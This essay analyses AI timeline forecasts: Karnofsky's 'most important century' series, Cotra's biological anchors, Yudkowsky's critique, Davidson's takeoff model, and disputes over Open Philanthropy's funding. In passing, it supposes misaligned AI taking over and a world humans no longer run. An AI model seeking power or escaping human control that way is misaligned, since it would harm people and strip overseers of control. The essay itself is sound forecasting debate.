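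In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think stagnation was the most likely future, because his chart of economic history showed growth accelerating. He was more guarded that October in a *New York Times* interview, *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (Klein, 2021), where he said that growth was not currently accelerating and that there were many reasons to regard stagnation as the default. He said he would consider stagnation much more likely if digital minds turned out to be impossible. The two statements are consistent only if AI arrives, so the case for this century depends almost entirely on the forecast of when it will.

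### How he combined the forecasts

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He presented these estimates alongside the results of the reports and a survey.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
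| Davidson's report on priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

Karnofsky treated only the survey and Cotra's report as estimates of the date. He used the other reports to answer people who thought such dates too outlandish to consider. Davidson's priors suggested that a few decades of failure are weak evidence about the next few. Roodman's curve and Davidson's report on growth made an economic explosion look less like a break with history. Muehlhauser's review of old AI predictions found that optimism had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Karnofsky concluded that it was unfair to call his forecast the latest in a long series of failed ones.

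This is cluster thinking in public, but he didn't say how much weight he gave each source. A simple average of the three sources in the table is about 38% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, both well below his figures. Giving Davidson's priors 15% of the weight and splitting the rest equally produces two thirds by 2100, but only about 45% by 2060. He may not have calculated an average at all. The outline calls Cotra's framework the main factor in his forecasts. In his summary of her report, he wrote that his best guesses were similar to hers and that he preferred to err on the conservative side. He seems to have started from her numbers and lowered them a little.

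In 2022, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tried to reconstruct how Karnofsky had weighed his three sources. It fitted curves to them and weighted each by the inverse of its variance, much as Karnofsky's own formula had done in 2011. This gave Cotra 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and Davidson 5%, and produced a combined forecast of about 40% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. The two critics judged Karnofsky's numbers reasonable but asked him to state his weights and to define transformative AI more clearly than as AI that brings "a new, qualitatively different future". Their figure for 2060 is lower than his partly because the fitted curves put Cotra's forecast at about 40% by that year, although her median was 2050. Weighting by variance also favors sources with narrower forecasts, whether or not that precision is justified.

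The agreement between the survey and Cotra is weaker evidence than it appears. The survey's 352 AI researchers were answering a 2016 email from Katja Grace, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Karnofsky admitted that they did not seem to be thinking very hard about the subject, and that a minority who got a slightly different question gave much later dates. He also noted that Roodman's range for explosive growth, 2043 to 2065, was not far from his own forecast, but Roodman's curve cannot be used to predict when AI will replace human labour. Karnofsky's forecast therefore depends mostly on Cotra's report, and using a cluster of methods offers little protection when one of them dominates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of her method, though he still found it useful.

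In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky gave at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would soon lead to a world that humans no longer run, and at least a 50% chance that such a world could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying his two-thirds probability of transformative AI this century by both 50% figures gives about 17%, which is roughly where his overall estimate of 15–30% for the "most important century" comes from. No report supports either 50% figure. Both depend on how complete automation must be and how AI could lock in the long-run future, and in two follow-up posts he concedes that he could have said more about these questions.

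### What the short version loses

The series is quick to read. Cold Takes estimates that seven of the main posts take 107 minutes in total, and it offers the whole series as four hours of audio. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* condenses Cotra's report of more than 200 pages into a 21-minute post.

The summary table leaves out much of the uncertainty. Cotra thought any probability from 2% to 45% was defensible for 2036, but the table gives "more than 10%". It lists Roodman's dates without Davidson's correction, which had moved the median to 2093. Roodman's warning to read his projection loosely is in a footnote to another post. The table omits Carlsmith's 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe, although misaligned AI was among Karnofsky's main worries. Some caveats stayed in the main text. In his post on Cotra's method, Karnofsky told readers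 that the method needed many uncertain estimates and had nothing like the history of expert work behind climate models.

Readers also had to follow links to find out who had reviewed the reports and what the reviewers had objected to. Karnofsky wrote that the reports had received "significant external expert review", and that the reviewers sometimes disagreed strongly but never seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear consensus. Cotra's reviewers included a safety researcher at DeepMind and a visiting researcher at Anthropic, so some of them were external to Open Philanthropy but not to the small group of people already concerned about AI. According to a footnote, nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's report or Muehlhauser's history. Karnofsky added the disclosure about Muehlhauser's history after the 2022 critics asked for it.

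Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* thanks ten "beta readers" by name, mainly for saying what did and did not make sense to them in the posts. This kind of feedback tests whether the writing is clear much more than whether the claims are true.

Karnofsky's series connected the reports. It explained what Davidson's report on growth and Cotra's on training costs implied together, which neither had done alone, and it let critics attack the whole argument at once. The moderator who reposted the series on LessWrong thought it might be the most compelling case anyone had written that we live in an exceptionally important time.

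### Too grand to believe

In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, Karnofsky (2021) shared the most natural objection, that such claims are "wild" enough to be suspicious, and said this was probably the biggest reason he had doubted them for years.

His post on the burden of proof tried to put a number on the suspicion. Humans have existed for somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million. (The philosopher William MacAskill had made a similar argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*)

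Karnofsky replied that centuries are not interchangeable. For most of the past there were few people and hardly any new technology. If humanity launches a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one, which he acknowledged was still about 100 times too low for his claim. By Bayes's rule, raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% requires evidence that is 180 to 430 times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it isn't. If the decisive century must instead be one of the 82 or so in which growth can continue at today's rate, the evidence need be only 14 to 35 times as likely. The strength of evidence required depends mostly on which centuries count as candidates, and that choice is as open to dispute as Davidson's choice of research projects comparable to AI.

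People have always claimed that their own cause matters more than any other, and most of them were wrong. Karnofsky answered that if everyone dismissed such claims automatically, the people who really did live in the most important century would dismiss theirs too. This is a good argument against automatic dismissal, but not against the milder rule he recommended in 2014, that stranger conclusions should have to be more robust.

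Other sceptics wanted to wait for a consensus among hundreds or thousands of experts, like the one on climate change. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but said that no field existed to produce a consensus and that waiting for one could take too long. He compared this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when institutions had good information but no familiar pattern to fit it into. He also cited Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one, and argued that someone might refute the idea if it became better known. The 2022 critique is a small example of this process, since it found real omissions and got one of them fixed. However, publicity attracts believers as well as critics, and experts who think an idea is silly can keep ignoring it after it becomes famous.

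### Klein's questions, and what to do

Klein told his listeners that he had a lot of trouble believing some of Karnofsky's predictions. He justified hearing Karnofsky out as an exercise in worldview diversification, an idea Open Philanthropy used to divide money. Klein meant by it keeping several views of the future in mind without choosing between them.

He doubted that a lack of ideas was holding growth back. He noted that drug companies have to test their products on people, that houses need wood, and that growth had already done great damage to the climate and to other species. Karnofsky replied that AI could produce very many candidate drugs at once, even if the trials still took years, and that running more AIs takes mainly metal, electricity and cooling, all of which he thought abundant in space. He added that if people could not turn the wealth into better lives, the development would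 be very bad news but still enormously important. That last answer supports the claim that the stakes are high, but not the claim that human living standards would soar, which still faces the objections about bottlenecks that economists had raised against Davidson.

Klein then asked whether people should build such systems at all. The world could easily afford to vaccinate its poorer countries that year and was not going to, so he saw little reason to trust it with digital minds. Karnofsky conceded that things might go as badly as Klein feared. He would prefer a slow process in which many people helped decide whether to go ahead, but he thought the economic incentives were too strong for the whole world to hold back. He also said that a world without growth made him nervous while so many people remained poor. But Klein was asking what people ought to do, and Karnofsky's prediction that they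 will probably build the technology anyway does not answer that question.

When Klein asked what a convinced listener should do, Karnofsky began, "I wish I had a better answer." Most of the actions he could name might turn out very good or very bad, depending on which considerations mattered most. He was comfortable recommending research on keeping AI systems under control, and finding and supporting more people who took the situation seriously and cared about humanity's interests. He accordingly ended the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, asking readers to put themselves in a position to act later. A funder could use the forecast to decide how soon to spend its money, but someone with an ordinary job got very little guidance. In January and February 2023, Cold Takes published more specific advice in posts on useful jobs, on spreading the message and on what AI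 companies could do.

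## The dispute over biological anchors, 2021–2026

Karnofsky's forecast for the century depended mostly on Cotra's report, so a flaw in her method would have weakened his series too. In December 2021 Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole method was worthless. The essay consists of invented conversations in which he debates Hans Moravec in 1988, Open Philanthropy in 2020, and a character called Humbali, who keeps asking what happens if Yudkowsky is wrong.

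### Yudkowsky's case

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thought they would use computation just as differently, and that people took comparisons of their computation seriously only because they knew too little about either to see how bad those comparisons were.

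In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He illustrated the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If someone guesses that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest people score 190, the law gives a date 15 years away. Even if the law is exactly true, that date is only as reliable as the guess of 200.

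Cotra used six anchors and wide ranges. Yudkowsky replied that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it adds nothing if none of the guesses has any connection to the answer. Cluster thinking likewise needs each of its models to be at least slightly informative.

He also expected Cotra's errors to lean toward overestimating the computation needed. Researchers gain knowledge and rarely lose it, so the best known way to build a mind keeps needing less computation. Around 2006 he had dismissed an estimate that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He did not know then which method would replace blind search, only that researchers would find a better one.

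Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky called this parameter "tunable" and calculated that, at that rate, researchers limited to the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

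Chess data from a commenter on the essay partly support him. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a program could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computation, whereas modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered far more for reaching the 1995 standard. But the old algorithms could not have reached the 2015 standard with any practical amount of computation, so algorithms mattered far more there. A single rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the level of performance it refers to.

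Yudkowsky gave the imaginary Open Philanthropy one reply that he could not fully answer. It argued that if Cotra's compute-heavy method would work, the compute it needs is an upper limit on what AGI requires, so her estimate is informative. If the method might not work, AGI could require more compute, so nobody can call her estimate predictably too high. Yudkowsky conceded "some justice" in this and separated his claim that the biological estimate gives very little information about timing from his claim that AGI will probably come sooner than Cotra thought. He gave no median date, but admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

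In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue on biological anchors, a character called Humbali argues that Yudkowsky should move his forecast towards 2050 simply because he might be wrong. Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty does not favour any particular year. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away spreads its probability very thinly, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. Yudkowsky was right about this, and Karnofsky later agreed that people with independent reasons to expect AGI soon had no reason to change their minds because of Cotra's report.

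### Moravec, Kurzweil and the thirty-year rule

Moravec, a roboticist, based his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He scaled up from it to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would match this by about 2010. According to Yudkowsky, they did so in 2008. Yudkowsky presented Moravec as having also predicted human-level AI for about 2010, which would make the forecast a clear failure.

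Commenters who looked up the book disputed that reading. One quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a computer with humanlike power to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Another found a section called "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. On their reading, the forecast had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote, and its hardware prediction has held up well. At the chip price in Carlsmith's brain study, $1,000 bought roughly 10¹³ FLOP per second in 2020, ten years ahead of Moravec's schedule.

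Ray Kurzweil made a worse forecast in 2001, when he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. In 2020, $1,000 bought about one two-thousandth of that speed. When Kurzweil gave a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why Moore's Law would keep its old pace once AI systems could do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the faster research was what would keep it on track. Yudkowsky thought this confused the graph with its cause, since human researchers had produced the trend and faster researchers should speed it up. Yudkowsky's essay also included a failed forecast of his own. In 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

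He attributed the common pattern to what he called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (December 2021), Karnofsky pointed out that he had used the same report to reach a median 40 years away, while people he knew had reached 15 years or less. A commenter then fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts. The full set matched Platt's law poorly, but it matched tolerably after he arbitrarily removed every predicted date later than 2100. Even a perfect match would not show that a given forecast is wrong, since a forecast of thirty years made in 2010 would be right if AGI arrived in 2040.

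### The replies

Karnofsky mainly objected that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra did not make, that developers would build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra had asked when those methods, which would be very expensive, would become affordable, and reasoned that by then somebody would have used them or found a cheaper route. Karnofsky called the resulting estimate a soft upper bound.

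Yudkowsky had already doubted that the expensive route would work. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for a future GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something similar to GPT would be a strong contender, given decades of further innovation. Language models have since gone far beyond the original GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. This is not a clean test of Yudkowsky's claim, though, because developers have also added new kinds of training and let models reason for longer before answering.

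The bounding defence has its own weakness. In a passage that Karnofsky quoted from her report, Cotra recommends reading its probabilities as "a rough central estimate", leaning neither early nor late. Karnofsky was therefore defending a more modest claim than most readers had taken from the report.

He also called Moravec's forecast impressive for one made decades ahead with no roadmap, but he was judging it against his own median of 2060, which nobody can check yet. His answer to the 20-watt analogy was better. He said he would take power consumption seriously if AI had steadily improved as its power use rose and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use. He thought computation, unlike power, met tests of this kind. His answer makes the choice of measure a question of evidence, whereas Yudkowsky had tried to rule out both at once.

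Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the argument in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the moon. Ships had been growing for centuries, so the scientist could work out a date for this. To Yudkowsky, Cotra's reliance on computation was like the scientist's reliance on the size of ships.

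Alexander answered that most discoveries in AI are ways of doing something already possible with less computation. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and everything researchers have learned has reduced the computation needed. Cotra's model already had a term for such reductions. Alexander ended with faint praise, concluding that her report should shift readers' beliefs by an amount that was not "literally zero" if natural and artificial things usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency and if computation reliably drives progress.

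He also changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes didn't do much. But faster algorithms bring the date forward, while slower hardware progress and smaller budgets push it back, so the changes partly offset each other. Changing one input at a time would have shown which ones mattered.

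The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspected that only one or two did. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought Cotra's elaborate model mainly restated the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. He added in passing that she had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research.

Another forum user worked through nostalgebraist's numbers and found nothing special about Moore's Law. About three orders of magnitude more computation raised the probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, and about four more raised it to 78%. Each order of magnitude therefore added roughly six percentage points, as expected in a model that spreads its probability over about twenty of them. Both critics were partly right. An order of magnitude has much the same effect in the model whether it comes from cheaper chips, bigger budgets or better algorithms. The most important inputs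 are therefore those that could be wrong by the most orders of magnitude, and small errors in a yearly growth rate add up to a large one over decades.

### One framework or one model among several

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, wanted people to build their forecasts inside Cotra's framework even if they rejected her anchors. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he said he would put much less weight on the brain-sized networks than Cotra had. For him, the useful question was how much computation would be enough with 2020 methods. He thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, and said Cotra gave this about a 50% chance.

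Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that the question had a clear meaning. If the methods of 2020 stop improving with added computation before reaching human level, no realistic amount of it is enough, so there is no definite requirement that better algorithms could halve. Kokotajlo's defenders could cite the chess results, in which hardware and algorithms had traded off quite smoothly at the standard of 1995. Kosoy could reply that they traded off less smoothly at the standard of 2015.

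Doubts about training data fit into the framework more easily than Kosoy's doubt. Someone who raised them under Karnofsky's reply was told to increase the weight in Cotra's spreadsheet for the chance that no realistic amount of computation is enough. Raising that weight from 10% to 25% and shrinking the others in proportion would lower a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 to about 42%. Changing a weight would not address Kosoy's doubt, because it concerns the unit that the whole spreadsheet uses.

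Karnofsky had instead combined the report with other sources, which protects a forecaster if the sources have different errors. This would have helped little here because the survey and Davidson's priors pointed to dates similar to Cotra's or later. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, averaging them with her result will have made the forecast worse. The weakness of Kokotajlo's approach was that a forecaster who replaced the anchors but kept Cotra's other inputs would also have kept her estimate of algorithmic progress.

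### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model assumed that human researchers would set the pace of progress until somebody trained a transformative system. In a report published in early 2023, Davidson allowed for AI speeding up the research before that point. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

Simple arithmetic shows why the change is so large. Suppose ten equal advances separate today's systems from AGI, and each takes researchers two years. Without help from AI, they need 20 years. If each advance produces AI tools that make the next one 10% faster to achieve, the total is

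2 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1⁹) = 13.5 years

Most of the saving comes near the end, when the tools are best. This is the effect that Yudkowsky had accused Kurzweil of ignoring.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, inviting Open Philanthropy's defenders to correct his account of its history. Someone who had helped build Davidson's takeoff model replied that Davidson had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking how robust the results were. The review meant to make the reports reliable therefore kept an important correction from most readers for about a year. Cotra's own revision to about 2040, published during that time, made a similar correction.

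A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group funded by Open Philanthropy, also replied to Yudkowsky. He agreed that Cotra's dates had been too late, and thought this was mainly because she had left out this acceleration. He still considered her approach the least bad way to forecast AGI, but thought forecasting the date mattered much less than preparing for an early one.

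### The comparison with data

The data suggest a different main reason. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander reported the comparison in February 2026. It uses effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
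|---|---|---|
| Training computation | About 2.8 times (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The figure of 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Both models came close on spending and the price of computation, roughly predicting the boom in data centres, but they left out the possibility that companies would train AI systems for longer. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap. AI systems had done little to speed up AI research by the time of Alexander's post, so Davidson's correction cannot explain why growth had already exceeded both models' forecasts.

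The gap has a large effect on the date because the growth compounds. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how long effective compute would take to reach various multiples of that amount if the yearly rates stayed constant.

| Growth needed | Roughly corresponds to | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 orders of magnitude | Short-horizon network | 14 | 8 |
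| 11 orders of magnitude | Medium-horizon network | 20 | 11 |
| 15 orders of magnitude | Long-horizon network | 27 | 15 |
| 18 orders of magnitude | Evolution | 32 | 17 |

Counting from 2020, the table's medium-horizon row gives 2040 at the assumed rate and 2031 at Epoch AI's. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. The choice of anchor matters less when progress is fast, because a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the date by more than five years at the slower rate but only about three at the faster one.

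However, constant rates are a strong assumption. If training computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year for 11 years, it would increase more than a million-fold. At Cotra's rate of improvement, cheaper hardware would account for a factor of only about 20, and the remaining factor of roughly 60,000 would have to come from bigger budgets and longer training runs. If it all came from budgets, a run that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost about $300 billion in 2031, roughly Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP.

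Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure. Cotra relied on an image-recognition study which implied that algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year, and she lowered that figure to about 1.3. Her adjustment explains a little under a third of her error on algorithms, again on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from the study. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Progress looks slower on easy tasks because researchers have already found most of the improvements.

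Uncertainty that large changes the date by many years. If training computation grows 3.6 times a year, covering 11 orders of magnitude takes 16 years when algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, 11 years when they improve threefold and 7 years when they improve tenfold. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had anticipated the problem. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, and he thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. Replacing those values with distributions would have given the early 2030s more than the roughly 10% chance in her report.

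### One bad input, or a bad form?

Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's framework had held up but that one wrong input had made its forecast wrong. Progress had come from computation, as she expected, and had stayed fairly smooth and measurable, and no new method had made her units useless. He thought the history should encourage forecasters, since correcting that input would have produced a forecast in 2020 that still looked good six years later.

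A critic on LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky's objection to the method still stood, and called the general problem "report-based epistemology". The critic compared Cotra's report to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five, which is often good enough. If one of the five is typically wrong by a factor of 1,000, the product is typically wrong by about as much, however careful the other four guesses are. On this view, long reports suit questions such as the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets, where every step resembles something people have measured.

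Yudkowsky agreed in the comments. He retold the story of an engineer who fixes a machine with one chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. He wrote that a 169-page report was the $5 part, and that any bureaucracy could pay for one that reached an unsurprising conclusion. He thought readers should judge forecasts only by whether each step is valid and whether the answer is right.

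By that standard it is too early to say who was right. AGI had not arrived when they were arguing, and Crox's corrected date of 2030 matches the opinions of many people in the field in 2026 but has not been tested against events. Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to score because he did not publish a median. He deserves credit for expecting faster progress than Cotra and for singling out algorithmic progress as a weak point. But he concluded that no number belonged there, whereas Crox put a better number into the same kind of model and got a very different date.

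Alexander's account leaves out another problem. Cotra had based her estimate of the computation needed partly on comparing nature with technology, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about the algorithms of 2020 specifically. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had also wanted somebody to repeat the comparisons for 1950 and 2000.

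Crox's correction to the rate of algorithmic progress makes this problem worse. If algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, mistaking the 2000 requirement for the 2020 one causes an error of about 190-fold. If they improve threefold, the error is about 3.5 billion-fold. The framework therefore needs a well-grounded starting point even more than before, and the early date Crox obtained may be partly due to luck. Alexander was unsure whether Cotra's weighted average of anchors had worked as intended or been lucky. He noted that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, so the most plausible anchor alone would have given nearly the same date. The LessWrong critic thought that absurd estimates at both ends were a reason to distrust the process that had produced the middle ones.

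The critics also have a fair complaint about how Cotra used her time, since the input she researched least turned out to matter more than the anchors, and the report's length did not indicate how accurate it was. However, she helped critics find the problem by warning about that input, and because she published her assumptions as numbers, Crox could compare them with data one at a time. Yudkowsky had warned in his essay that so many alternative calculations would give the report more authority than it deserved, even with its caveats. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had released the report as a draft in several Google documents and had never promoted it as a finished product.

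Another commenter on the LessWrong post described a different way to write such a report. In 2015 he had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. He explained this in the introduction and, instead of a number, gave his readers a flowchart of possible developments with a suggested response to each. That would suit a funder who can wait to see which developments occur. Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on AI before it could know, and some estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, stated or not, would have influenced that decision.

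## How far the reports governed grants and opinion

Yudkowsky thought the reports were wrong and had done harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in December 2025, he claimed that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AI to be 30 or more years away and the risk of ruin to be under 10%. He also believed these views had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5%, which he blamed on the multiple stage fallacy.

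He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that his institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those premises. To change his mind, he wanted evidence from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had to show either that people with earlier dates or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count proof that staff could disagree freely in conversation.

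### Where the money went

Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016 because of his own 10% estimate. Cotra's draft came four years later and Carlsmith's report five years later, so the reports cannot have caused that decision and could only have affected later grants.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied in the LessWrong thread that, as far as he could tell, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had funded work on scenarios where AI arrives sooner and poses more risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. A funder can therefore plan mainly for early AI even if it thinks early AI is unlikely.

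Suppose a funder gives transformative AI an 18% chance of arriving by 2036, as Cotra did, and thinks a grant would do five times as much good in that case as it would otherwise. The early scenario contributes 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 to the grant's expected value and the later ones contribute 0.82 × 1 = 0.82, so more than half comes from the early scenario. If the funder doubles the probability to 36%, the early scenario's share rises to about three quarters. The funder would probably choose similar grants under either forecast, though the higher one gives more reason to hurry.

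Yudkowsky held to his criticism of Open Philanthropy. He had compared it to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship who concedes a 10% chance of trouble by next week while someone else directs people to the lifeboats. He answered that whether such a passenger helps depends on what everyone would do without him. He also thought that funders who describe a danger as distant and survivable tend to get papers that do more harm than good, partly because of whom they select and partly because researchers know who pays them. Shlegeris objected that Open Philanthropy was among the main organisations acting on the possibility that the ship would sink soon.

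Neither side sorted the grants by the scenario they were meant for, so the claim about where most of the money went remains an informed impression. But the 2016 decision confirms Shlegeris's general point that a median date does not determine a portfolio.

Reputation may explain some decisions better than forecasts do. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. That was in 2016, so neither report can have influenced the choice, and Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI millions. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed that from mid-2023 or early 2024 Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation restricted which projects Open Philanthropy's staff could fund. If he is right, a better forecast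 would not have helped the excluded projects. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest.

### What people around Open Philanthropy believed

The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI accepted Yudkowsky's summary of the organisation's beliefs in 2020, but said it left out a lot of detail. Some of that detail suggests earlier dates for AGI. MacAskill recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI might be five years away, and that many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. Ord reported an exercise that year in which eight members of the Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts without seeing each other's. Their median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

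Ord's figures are good evidence against the charge about Oxford. They are weaker evidence about public influence, since readers in 2020 could download Cotra's draft but not the eight curves. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but did not want to say so publicly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that memory is accurate, public documents made the people around Open Philanthropy look more relaxed than they were.

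Davidson's takeoff model raises the same problem. An early version existed well before ChatGPT, but an unpublished spreadsheet could not shift public opinion, and nobody in the thread showed that it had affected funding. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher doubted that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until ChatGPT made early dates respectable, because two months was far too short for a sluggish organisation to notice the change in mood, revise its strategy and polish a long report.

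Yudkowsky's description fits less well on the level of risk. In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky thought this was an unhelpful thing to say on a sinking ship, and suspected that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view, and that his own view had been far more pessimistic since 2010 than the moderate position Yudkowsky attributed to effective altruists.

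The "most important century" series is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy's leaders promoted late dates for transformative AI, because it put the chance of arrival by about 2060 at 50%. But most of its readers probably expected transformative AI even later, if at all, so the series would have moved them toward earlier dates, as Yudkowsky wanted, though not as far as he wanted. People who already expected AI by 2030 may have moved toward later dates.

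### Deference

Grantees had a reason to adopt their funder's opinions. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher remembered asking someone from Open Philanthropy, which was then funding the centre, about a belief. The person refused to answer because they did not want grantees to fit their work to the funder's views. He found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to be swayed.

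Such discretion can have had only a limited effect once Cotra's and Carlsmith's numbers were public, and it does not match what Yudkowsky says other staff told him. Different employees may have behaved differently. The researcher agreed that some communities deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, but attributed this more to its reputation for clear thinking than to its money. He saw the same deference among Yudkowsky's admirers, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

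Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had questioned Karnofsky's way of combining models, saw the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. He wrote that it was awkward that their authors worked for a big funder, but that having conversations at that level of detail mattered more. Yudkowsky agreed that the authors were earnest, but he thought that keeping the wish to please funders and friends from influencing one's beliefs was a hard problem, and that Open Philanthropy had never treated it as one.

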